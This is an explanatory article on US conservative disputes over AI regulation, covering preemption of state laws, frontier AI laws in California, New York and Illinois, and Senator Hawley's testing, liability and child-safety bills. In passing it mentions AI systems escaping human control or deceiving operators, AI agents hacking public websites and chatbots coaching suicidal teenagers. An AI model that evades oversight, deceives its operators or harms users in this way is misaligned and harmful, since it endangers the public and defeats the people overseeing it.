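# Libertarian and tech-right criticism of the populist right's AI scepticism

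## Who on the right attacks populist AI scepticism, and what are they attacking?

Since 2025 American conservatives have disagreed openly about how far government should restrain AI. The populist right, meaning conservatives who distrust large companies and judge policy by its effect on ordinary workers, families and communities, wants government to restrain AI companies. Its best-known voices on AI are Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri; Steve Bannon, the broadcaster and former White House strategist; and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who was in the House when the dispute began. Their critics are free-market think tanks, technology investors who support Republicans, and politicians whose first concern is China. President Trump has mostly sided with the critics, although many of the populists are among his most loyal supporters.

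Much of the fight is over whether Congress or the states should regulate AI. Congress has passed little AI legislation, so states have passed their own. The critics call the result a patchwork, meaning that one company must obey many differing state laws at once. They want preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Their first attempt was a proposed ten-year moratorium on states enforcing AI-specific laws.

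### What the populists hold

Hawley made his case at length in September 2025 at the National Conservatism Conference, a gathering of nationalist and religious conservatives, and Senator Josh Hawley's office (2025) published extracts in *ICYMI*. He presented AI as opposed to the "common man", arguing that its builders share a transhumanist wish to escape human limits and that the technology, on its present course, entrenches the people who already hold the most power. He cited one chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. He also pointed to internal Meta documents that permitted "sensual" chatbot conversations with minors, and to a teenager's suicide that he blamed on ChatGPT. To protect children, he asked for enforceable technical standards and serious thought about age verification.

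By January 2026 Hawley had added electricity prices to his case against AI. He told Axios, for its article *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy*, that data centres would push up household bills and that Republicans should be the party of working people and vulnerable children. He had by then introduced bills on copyright, layoffs, chatbots for minors and AI collaboration with China. Later in 2026 he made his case at a gala held by American Compass, a populist think tank with close ties to Vice President JD Vance. The Dispatch described a "searing critique" of AI's course and a call for the party to act against disruption of the labour market. Hours earlier Trump had signed an order asking AI companies to voluntarily let the government review new models before release. Hawley did not criticise the president, but the magazine took the speech as an implicit rebuke to Vance. About 500 people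 heard it, including the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, so this faction has an audience inside the administration.

Bannon closed the same 2025 conference. He granted that AI could have "tremendous upsides" but told the audience, "you're looking into a bottomless pit", a downside that nobody could yet describe. He also did not want Silicon Valley engineers, whose loyalty to the country he doubted, deciding for everyone else. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, called for something close to a holy war on AI developers, while some other speakers conceded that AI was here to stay and might do good if properly harnessed. Because views on the populist right differ this much, an argument that defeats Miller's position may not apply to Hawley's.

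Greene's position is about the Constitution more than the technology, and one can hold it without thinking AI especially dangerous. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) quotes her November 2025 post: "There should not be a moratorium on states rights for AI." She added that states must keep the power to legislate on AI "and anything else" for their own benefit.

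### Three groups of critics

The critics often sign the same letters, but they reason from different premises, and evidence that would trouble one group can leave another unmoved.

Free-market think tanks start from permissionless innovation, the principle that the law should allow new technology by default and regulate it only after someone has shown harm. Companies release products without asking permission, though general laws against fraud, discrimination and unfair dealing apply from the first day. Legislators then learn from use which risks are real and write new rules only where the old ones fail. Supporters argue that nobody knows beforehand which uses will hurt people, so early rules are likely to forbid the wrong things, and nobody sees the products that never appear. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues for a "try-first" approach, with regulatory sandboxes in which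 companies test tools under relaxed rules. Adam Thierer of R Street, a conservative-leaning institute, first proposed the moratorium in 2024, according to R Street's *How a GOP rift doomed a ban on state AI laws*. The Competitive Enterprise Institute and Americans for Tax Reform also belong to this group.

Hawley could accept the principle and still disagree, because he says the harm has already happened and names the parents who told him about it. The dispute is then over the remedy rather than the burden of proof. Cato would let parents choose their children's AI tools, and it warns that age checks endanger every user's privacy. It proposes giving workers who lose their jobs modest, unconditional grants within weeks. Cato welcomed the White House's 2026 proposals but also accused the administration of apparent hypocrisy on free speech, citing its dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

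The tech right consists of technology investors, founders and allied officials who support Republicans and want AI built quickly with few rules. Prominent members include the venture capitalists David Sacks, Marc Andreessen and Joe Lonsdale. They argue from growth and abundance. The accelerationists among them go further and hold that faster technological progress is good in itself, and that slowing AI does more harm than building it. Their case depends on AI's benefits being very large, whereas Cato's principle of permissionless innovation assigns the burden of proof and would apply even to a trivial gadget. According to Weigel, Sacks warned in November 2025 that a "reversal" of AI investment could cause a recession. If he was right, the economy had come to depend heavily on that investment, but showing that child-safety rules or state laws would cause the reversal would take a further argument.

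Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data and defence contractor Palantir, represented this group before the populists in person. He told the National Conservatism audience that technology founders were as heroic as the Founding Fathers. Miller told him that the AI industry had "virtually no ideological overlap" with the national conservative movement.

China-race hawks argue first from national power. Their leading example in Congress is Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. The committee's *ICYMI* statement in favour of his moratorium presented it first as a way to "beat China in the AI race". Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank that is not specifically conservative, made the same case, telling StateScoop that China pursues a coordinated national strategy while America would "shackle"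 its companies with conflicting state rules. The populists do not deny the rivalry, and Hawley wants to restrict AI work with China. They object to the sacrifices Americans are expected to make to win. Michael Toscano, who directs a family-policy technology programme, complained at the 2025 conference that the official message was that Americans should give up "a happier future for your children and grandchildren" to win.

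The groups overlap a good deal. Cruz's list of supporters included the free-market campaign groups Americans for Prosperity and the Club for Growth, as well as manufacturers, retailers and technology trade associations. Many of them made both the patchwork and China arguments. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, also on the list, offered a milder defence, calling the moratorium a "pragmatic compromise" that would allow time to develop consistent rules based on evidence.

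Financial interests are easiest to trace on the tech right. Andreessen and Lonsdale invest in AI companies, and Sankar helps to run a company that sells AI. Sacks has "extensive AI and crypto investments", according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group hostile to corporate influence in government. Bloomberg Government reported in *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) that Microsoft and Meta treated the moratorium as a top priority. A financial interest is a reason to want outside evidence when an investor forecasts what regulation would cost, though it does not make the investor's argument wrong.

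Sacks's official position also changed, so the dates of his remarks matter. In 2025 he was Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, which the press called "AI czar". He was a special government employee, a status meant for people who work at most 130 days in any 365. In a September 2025 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office noted that such employees have looser ethics rules and may take private pay for time spent on government work. He left the post on 26 March 2026, telling Bloomberg Television that his time in that status had run out, and became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, Reuters reported. The council's members include Andreessen and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026). In October, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was given the White House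 AI portfolio, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Most of these groups' published criticism targets Hawley's bills and the defeat of the moratorium. Little of it addresses Greene in detail, probably because her statement of principle and threatened vote gave critics less to analyse than Hawley's bills did.

### From the moratorium to the bills of 2026

The House passed a ten-year moratorium in May 2025 as part of Trump's budget bill. Senate Republicans were using reconciliation, which spares a budget bill the usual 60-vote hurdle but allows only provisions about spending and revenue. Cruz therefore tied the ban to funding by requiring states to stop enforcing their AI laws if they wanted part of a new $500 million AI fund, run through the federal broadband programme. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said the wording also let the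 federal government take back grants from the programme's existing $42.45 billion, which Cruz denied, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* (2025).

Populists were only part of the opposition. The Texas Tribune (2025) listed four Republican senators as the most ardent opponents: Hawley, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Rand Paul of Kentucky, who is a libertarian. Inside Privacy counted 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors who also opposed the measure.

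At the end of June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a weaker version of the moratorium, which would have lasted five years and spared state laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses. Blackburn withdrew within a day. In a statement printed in Hendrix (2025), *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, she said the deal could let technology companies go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She added on the floor that Congress had failed to legislate on online privacy or AI while the states had succeeded, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. She would not block state laws until federal protections existed. The libertarian magazine Reason wrote more bluntly that Blackburn "reneged", in *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

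Early on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium from the bill, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. Cruz voted to remove his own proposal. After the compromise collapsed, he lacked the votes to save the original version, so he urged colleagues to take it out and suggested a voice vote, which does not record how each senator voted. Blackburn insisted on a recorded vote, Axios (2025) reported.

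Almost no senator would go on record for a text its sponsor had abandoned, so the count does not show that 99 senators oppose preemption. Cruz was one of the 99, and within months he was trying again to pass preemption. Some Republicans had worried about broadband grants, a problem specific to this bill. Cruz said on the floor that the compromise "would have passed easily" (quoted in Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline*, 2025), but the Senate never voted on it, so neither his claim nor the opposite one has been tested. Thierer thought that Republican hostility to Big Tech had made the difference, which fits Blackburn's words better than it fits the governors, who had state powers to defend. Greene had said she would not support the final budget bill if the moratorium came back.

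The proposal has since returned in several forms:

- December 2025: Congress left a ban on state AI laws out of the annual defence bill. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, had already told reporters that the idea was "controversial", in remarks carried by Fox News. Attention moved to a planned executive order, and pro-Trump podcasters turned on its presumed architect, as described in the Institute for Family Studies' *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks* (2025).
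- Later that month: Trump signed the order. By Cato's account it favoured a national approach, left states free to enforce their general laws, and called for legislation. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the matter went back to Congress.
- March 2026: The White House published a legislative framework. It asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but to leave alone state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, along with local zoning of AI facilities. Those exceptions go some way towards what Blackburn had wanted.
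- June 2026: Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a House draft that would preempt state laws for three years, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It was the best chance yet of significant federal action, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, yet industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it.
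- September 2026: Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would override state laws while placing a duty of care on AI companies and letting Washington block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The 2025 moratorium had offered no federal rules in exchange for the state ones.

Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026. Democrats will control both chambers from January, when any bills the outgoing Congress has not passed will lapse. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state AI laws to survive the change, though the new majority could also produce a federal standard. DiMolfetta reported that Clayton's task force on AI's risks and opportunities has 120 days to finish its work, so it should deliver its findings to the White House early in 2027.

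## Would separate state AI laws hold back American AI?

If the patchwork of state laws outlives this Congress, free-market critics expect it to slow American AI and hurt small companies most. Thierer (2025) gave the fullest version of this argument to a House subcommittee in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*. He argued that an AI company sells one model nationwide, but each state can attach different duties to it. The company can hardly build fifty versions or give up a market the size of California, so it follows the strictest rules that any large state imposes, and people elsewhere get a product shaped by a legislature they did not elect. Complying takes lawyers and paperwork, which large firms can afford more easily than small ones. On this point, Thierer quoted the line "paperwork favors the powerful" from an interview with Jennifer Pahlka, a former White House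 technology official.

Differences in wording add to the cost. Thierer pointed out that state bills define "high risk" AI, and sometimes AI itself, in different ways, so a company may have to classify the same product several times.

James Erwin, who writes for Americans for Tax Reform's Digital Liberty project, aimed the argument at Republicans who had defended states' rights. After the 99 to 1 vote, he wrote in *The Senate misses its moment on AI* that voting against a moratorium would "empower Sacramento at the expense of Nashville". Republicans had voted to end California's permission to set tougher car emissions standards than the federal ones, and he thought the same logic applied to AI: "either Congress sets the standards or California will". The comparison is weaker than it looks because carmakers freed from California's standards still have to meet federal ones, whereas the moratorium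 came with no federal AI standard. The moratorium would also have restrained Tennessee's lawmakers as much as California's.

Cato asks for a federal AI law, not just a ban on state ones. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (October 2026), Londono assessed Senator Cantwell's frontier AI framework. He thought a federal framework could help consumers and industry if it was "a unifying, preemptive statute". He argued that experience with earlier digital technologies had shown a patchwork of state laws to be "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

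The critics complain both that the strictest state will set the rules for the whole country and that companies will face fifty sets of obligations. These complaints are in tension. If companies follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, they already have a single national rule, though perhaps a bad one chosen by the wrong people. They face fifty sets of obligations only if state rules contradict each other or require separate work.

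### Bills, laws and costs

Thierer told the subcommittee that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the country, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. Erwin likewise wrote of "more than one thousand state proposals". Sacks has spoken of 1,200 state AI laws, but he was probably counting bills too, since his figure is so close to the others. Many bills never pass, and although companies may want to monitor them, they have to comply only with those that become law.

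The totals also mix different subjects. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology firms, surveyed state AI legislation in 2026. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, reported that nearly every state with a legislative session had introduced some. The survey covered chatbots, children's safety online, watermarks and digital replicas of real people, as well as safety rules for AI developers. A law on development governs how a company tests or releases a model, while a law on use governs what someone does with it, such as screening job applicants. Thierer would stop states from regulating development but let them punish harmful uses under their general laws.

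The worry about development centres on a few states. In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Frazier and Thierer accused legislators in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York of trying to impose their will on the rest of the country. The Associated Press reported in June, in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after the president warned them not to.

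The critics argue that separate state laws would raise costs, but they offer few measurements. Jones wrote that inconsistent rules "can increase compliance costs" but gave no figure. Thierer's testimony has no total either, though a note refers to two essays by Will Rinehart on what AI legislation might cost. *The high price of regulating AI*, an article in the Washington Examiner, called regulatory fragmentation "a tax on experimentation". The reasoning is plausible, because reading a statute takes about as long at a firm of 20 people as at a firm of 20,000, but much depends on whether the statute applies to the smaller firm at all.

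### A start-up and a frontier developer

Three state laws are aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. They are California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect at the start of 2027. These laws are aimed at a developer with revenue in the billions, not at a start-up with 20 employees that pays for access to another company's model and builds a tool on it to sort job applications.

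California's and New York's laws barely apply to the start-up, because they define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and the start-up has trained no such model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that companies that only use other people's models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers under New York's act. In early estimates of the reach of California's SB 53, the United States Studies Centre counted three models above the law's thresholds in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, and Brookings estimated in *What is California’s AI safety law* that it covered five to eight companies.

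Even if the start-up did train a frontier model, it would face the heaviest duties in either state only if it were a "large" frontier developer, meaning one whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's amended act would still require a smaller developer to publish a short report on each new model, including details such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and to report serious safety incidents. But the act's fines for failing to publish or report apply only to large developers. California also requires a public report from frontier developers of every size, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

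Large developers have much more to do. In California and New York they must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which both states define similarly, as roughly more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. After a critical safety incident, California allows 15 days for a report and New York 72 hours, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A company that meets New York's deadline will also meet California's. The stricter state therefore does set national practice, as Thierer predicts, but this adds little work, because these incidents should be rare and a company facing one would be investigating it anyway.

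Some duties do accumulate from state to state. New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement, renew it every two years and pay a share of the state's cost of administering the act. Illinois will require an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such state requirement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The advocacy group Transparency Coalition, in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, compares the auditors to financial accountants, since they would check a developer's safety protocols and its compliance with the law. Audits are probably the most expensive of these duties, and the companies that need them have the revenue to pay. The fines are modest by comparison. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any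 company large enough to owe it, and the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 gives the same maximum for each violation there.

The three laws also have much in common. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, finds that all three are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. His view carries some weight here because Rinehart, who supports the moratorium, works at the same institute. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also finds "signs of an emerging consensus" on published safety frameworks, including in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

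New York deliberately brought its AI law closer to California's. In September 2025 its governor, Kathy Hochul, complained that it was hard when every state had its own rules. At the time, New York's RAISE Act defined large developers by computing power. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how the state replaced that test with California's $500 million threshold and lowered the maximum fine for a first violation, which had been $10 million. The libertarian Reason Foundation had recommended much the same thing before the amendment, in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. It praised California's SB 53 for relying on disclosure rather than permission, but warned that if five or ten more states wrote their own definitions, developers would have "a dozen different playbooks". Michigan's bill, for example, used a different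 definition, covering any company that had spent $100 million in a year and at least $5 million on a single model, regardless of computing power.

California's legislators accepted the patchwork argument within their own state. SB 53 overrides city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to the bill summary in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

All three states also leave room for a national standard. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), a state agency may decide that a federal rule is at least as strict as the state's own, and a developer may then follow the federal rule instead. In California and New York this applies only to incident reports, while Illinois also covers safety frameworks and audits. The provisions do not reduce developers' work until a suitable federal rule exists, and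 state officials decide which rules qualify.

These laws may affect the start-up indirectly. In *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, the law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman told New York businesses that the act would not directly regulate most of them, but that they might notice its effects when customers and suppliers checked each other's risks. The model's developer might also pass on some of its costs. Both effects are much smaller than the burden Thierer describes for small firms.

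### When the law follows the use

The small-business argument is much stronger against laws on uses of AI, because these can apply to a product regardless of how much computing power went into it. Colorado's 2024 act covered AI that was a substantial factor in "consequential" decisions about people, such as whom to hire. If the start-up sold its tool to a Colorado employer, the act would treat the start-up as the developer of a high-risk system, even if another company had trained the underlying model. The employer would be the "deployer" and have its own duties. The act as signed excused deployers with fewer than 50 employees from several of these duties but gave small developers no matching exemption.

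Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, warned that his own state's law would "create a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI". By the time Thierer testified, Polis had endorsed a moratorium and Colorado's lawmakers had voted to delay the act. If a second state passed a similar law with a different definition of a consequential decision, the start-up might have to assess the same tool twice and get different answers, and no revenue threshold would exempt it.

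Thierer's requests to Congress do not quite match this evidence. He asked it first to override state laws on frontier models, which barely affect small firms, and only then to override the audits and impact assessments that states use against algorithmic bias, which could burden small firms heavily. He does have other reasons for the first request that do not depend on compliance costs. He argued that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence needed to judge frontier risks, and that their rules affect people far outside the state.

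Preempting state laws on uses of AI also loses political support. A start-up that sold companion chatbots would have to follow state chatbot rules, and Blackburn refused to give up child-safety rules of that kind, among others. Thierer suggested that the federal government help states agree on common definitions for child-safety rules, which would reduce duplication while keeping the protection.

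### Should Congress override the states?

In December 2025, the security technologist Bruce Schneier answered the patchwork argument by saying that other industries live with state rules. Insurance is one example. In support of Thierer's side, Congress has overridden state rules that got in the way of aviation, railways, and food and drug safety, but each of those fields has federal safety rules. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which both Thierer and Erwin cite, is a better precedent for a bare moratorium because it barred state taxes on internet access and created no federal tax in their place. However, a missing safety rule can leave people unprotected, whereas a missing tax mainly reduces state revenue.

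Defenders of state laws point out that states are acting because Congress has not. If the moratorium had stopped California from enforcing SB 53, no federal duty to publish a safety framework or report a dangerous incident would have replaced it. Thierer answers that the states' general laws would still apply and that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation could oversee frontier models. He also told Congress that it could consider new transparency or liability rules at the same time. The general laws, however, would not require developers to publish risk assessments before anyone was harmed.

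Preemption can also lock in a weak standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objected that California did not require companies' safety commitments to be adequate or to be verified by outsiders. Illinois has since required outside audits. Congress seems to be learning from the states, although Thierer says they cannot serve as laboratories when one or two large ones bind everyone else. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the proposed Great American AI Act would combine transparency and incident-reporting duties like SB 53's with a system of independent audits.

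Greene's constitutional objection would stand even if a national rule were cheaper. Thierer appeals to the same Constitution, which gives Congress authority over interstate commerce so that states cannot put up barriers against each other. This is a good answer to anyone who doubts that Congress may preempt state laws, but it does not show that Congress should. He adds that courts can strike down state laws that burden interstate commerce far more than they benefit the state, though he does not want Congress to wait for them. It could be a long wait, since in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the farms affected were in other states.

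Cato and R Street have not sided with Greene, but among libertarians, Senator Paul opposed the moratorium, and the Reason Foundation would accept narrow, matching state laws until there is a federal law. Not everyone who prefers Congress to the states wants lighter rules. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, argue that Congress rather than the states must act decisively to control a technology so important to national security.

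California may soon give the critics a better case than SB 53 did. According to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Governor Gavin Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, compulsory outside oversight and emergency power to shut AI down on 18 November 2026. He would also cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. A developer can comply with two reporting deadlines by meeting the shorter one, but would find it much harder to confine a shutdown or a limit on research to one state. Congress could still act first. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, notes that many incoming members want heavy regulation but Trump can veto it, and thinks this leaves room for a light federal law.

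## Would Josh Hawley's federal bills slow American AI and help China?

The free-market critics want a single set of federal AI rules, but they oppose the ones Josh Hawley has proposed. On 29 September 2025, he and two Democratic senators introduced the two bills that his critics attack most. One would require developers of the largest models to submit them for federal testing, and the other would let people sue over harm caused by AI. The critics argue that both would hold back American companies but not Chinese ones.

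### What the Energy Department could demand

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold that California and New York also use. Developers would have to take part and, on request, give the energy secretary whatever the programme needed. That could include a system's code, training data and weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are enough to run a copy of it. The department would test how likely each system was to escape human control, deceive its operators, threaten critical infrastructure or seriously damage the labour market.

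A developer that did not comply could not release the system, whether by selling access or publishing the weights, and would be fined at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation and a former Trump administration technology adviser, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* quotes him and describes the bill as requiring "testing and approval before deployment". The bill's text contains no approval step. The department would test a system and send the developer a report on its risks. A developer that had met every request could release the system even if the report was alarming.

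Ball's objection still has some merit. The bill gives the department no deadline for finishing its tests and does not limit how often the secretary may ask for more material. A secretary who wanted to delay a release could keep asking, and a company that released its model anyway would risk the daily fine. Ball also has a recent example of officials using their power against an AI company, since the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop its ban on certain military uses. He then called the federal government the world's most aggressive AI regulator, according to Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*. A deadline after which the developer could release its model would meet much of his objection.

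Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, noted that the department would gain no formal power to regulate, but called the compulsory disclosure and fines "a de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow into active regulation. That prediction is more plausible because the bill would require the secretary to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements, within 360 days. Congress would have to pass another law to create it.

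### Does the bill permit nationalisation?

Reason's two articles disagree about whether the bill would let the department nationalise AI. The earlier one correctly reports that the programme would have to recommend measures "including potential nationalization". The later one warns that if the department thought disasters likely enough, it "would be allowed to nationalize the technology". The bill grants no such power. It tells the programme to "develop proposed options" for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that can match or exceed people at most tasks and could plausibly escape human control. The programme may propose nationalisation, but the department would need authority from another law to take over a company.

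Reason's claim about investment depends partly on this mistake. The magazine argues that fewer people will try to advance AI if the government may seize any company whose product is too good. An official study of nationalisation might still make investors nervous. But Reason also reports that venture capital firms put $259 billion into AI companies in 2025, and that forecasters expected half a trillion dollars of capital spending on AI in 2026. Hawley's bill has not visibly frightened investors, though they may have expected it to fail.

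The bill would also cover fewer models than its critics suggest. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. David Sacks warned on 30 November that a threshold that low could burden smaller developers and help richer rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He put leading models at about 10^27 operations, which Hawley's bill would cover. The bill as written would therefore slow the industry less than its critics fear, but it would also protect the public less than Hawley hopes. The secretary could propose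 a new definition, but Congress would have to pass it into law.

The Senate sent the bill to Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee, and the bill tracker Legisletter showed no further action by June 2026 (*S. 2938*). In September, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote. AI agents had recently hacked into public websites, and the senators wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act before the election, and Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

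Wider Senate negotiations had also stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). A Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill by Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). At a hearing on 30 September, Blumenthal was still asking colleagues to support the testing bill.

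### Who could sue over AI, and for what?

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would bring AI systems under federal product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for harm their products cause. Its lead sponsor is Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat. The bill would let individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue an AI developer in federal court over death, injury, damaged property, financial loss, harm to reputation or emotional distress.

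They would have to prove that the developer had done one of four things and that this had caused the harm:

- designed the system carelessly;
- failed to give adequate instructions or warnings;
- broken an explicit promise about the product;
- supplied it in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition.

A developer would be strictly liable for a dangerous defect, even if it had taken every possible care. A plaintiff alleging careless design would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. A deployer, the party using the system, would be liable if it had substantially modified or deliberately misused the system. It could also be held liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction.

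Hawley defended the bill by pointing out that parents can already sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child. "Why should AI be treated any differently?" he asked in the Senate Judiciary Committee's announcement. Reason compared AI with guns and argued that people who misuse a tool, not its manufacturer, should be held responsible.

A chatbot that coaches a suicidal teenager is like a toy that breaks in a child's hands, because the harm comes from the product itself. The gun comparison is closer when a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write fraudulent emails. The bill would require proof of a defect or another failing by the developer, but a developer could not escape strict liability by pointing to misuse that was reasonably foreseeable. Reason is right that this could make developers pay for some of what criminals do.

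Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology group, told Reason that strict liability would have discouraged the experiments behind AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes. His claim is hard to test, but AlphaFold's developer was a Google company that could afford lawyers, and a wrong protein prediction is less likely to injure a member of the public than a chatbot is.

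This bill poses a greater risk to small companies than the testing bill does. Its definition of AI covers almost any software that makes predictions or recommendations, and the bill has no exemption for small companies or small models. The start-up with the hiring tool could count as a developer, as it did under Colorado's 2024 act. States could also keep stronger protections, so the bill would not end the patchwork of state laws. It would apply to harm that happened before it became law, which the National Law Review said raised potential concerns about fairness and due process.

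Even so, the LEAD Act fits permissionless innovation better than the testing bill does, because courts would act only after somebody was hurt. Free-market critics could reasonably reply that existing law already allows this. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told Hawley's September hearing that state injury law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers over unfair practices could already be used to hold AI companies accountable. He still urged Congress to adopt strict liability, Roll Call reported in *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

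The LEAD Act gained two more co-sponsors in March 2026, and PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker, had listed no roll-call vote on it by August. Hawley has since announced a narrower bill on hacking by AI agents. It would make companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness is harder to prove than a defect, so this bill should worry careful developers less than the LEAD Act does.

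### Children, training data and Hawley's reply

The GUARD Act has got further than either of these bills. It would ban AI companions for minors and impose criminal penalties on companies whose products solicit children sexually or coach them towards self-harm. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0 in April 2026, according to Hawley's Free Press article *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (2026). In June it was still waiting for a full Senate vote, and Hawley blamed pressure from technology companies for the delay.

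Reason objects to the GUARD Act mainly on privacy grounds. Chatbot companies would have to freeze every account until its owner proved their age, for example with a government identity document. AU10TIX, an identity-checking service used by TikTok and Uber, had left personal information exposed for more than a year. But Reason did not expect the act to seriously hinder development of the underlying models, which weakens any claim that it would help China.

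Hawley's AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act could affect the models more directly. According to Reason, it would "cripple" developers by stopping them from training on copyrighted works without permission, even works they had bought legally. Reason did not list it among the bills with a strong chance of passing. All four bills face the January deadline for unfinished legislation.

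Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute accepts more of Hawley's case than most of his critics do. In an interview summarised by Chicago's Morning Answer (*Senator Hawley's AI Concerns Are Legitimate But His Government-First Conclusions Are Wrong*), she called his concerns real but argued that officials cannot foresee the future or direct technology better than the people who understand it. She would leave children's safety mainly to parents, who know their own children and already have controls on phones and other devices. She also argued that companies have good reasons to behave responsibly. Anthropic, for example, let about 200 organisations use a powerful model before its public release to find weaknesses in their own systems.

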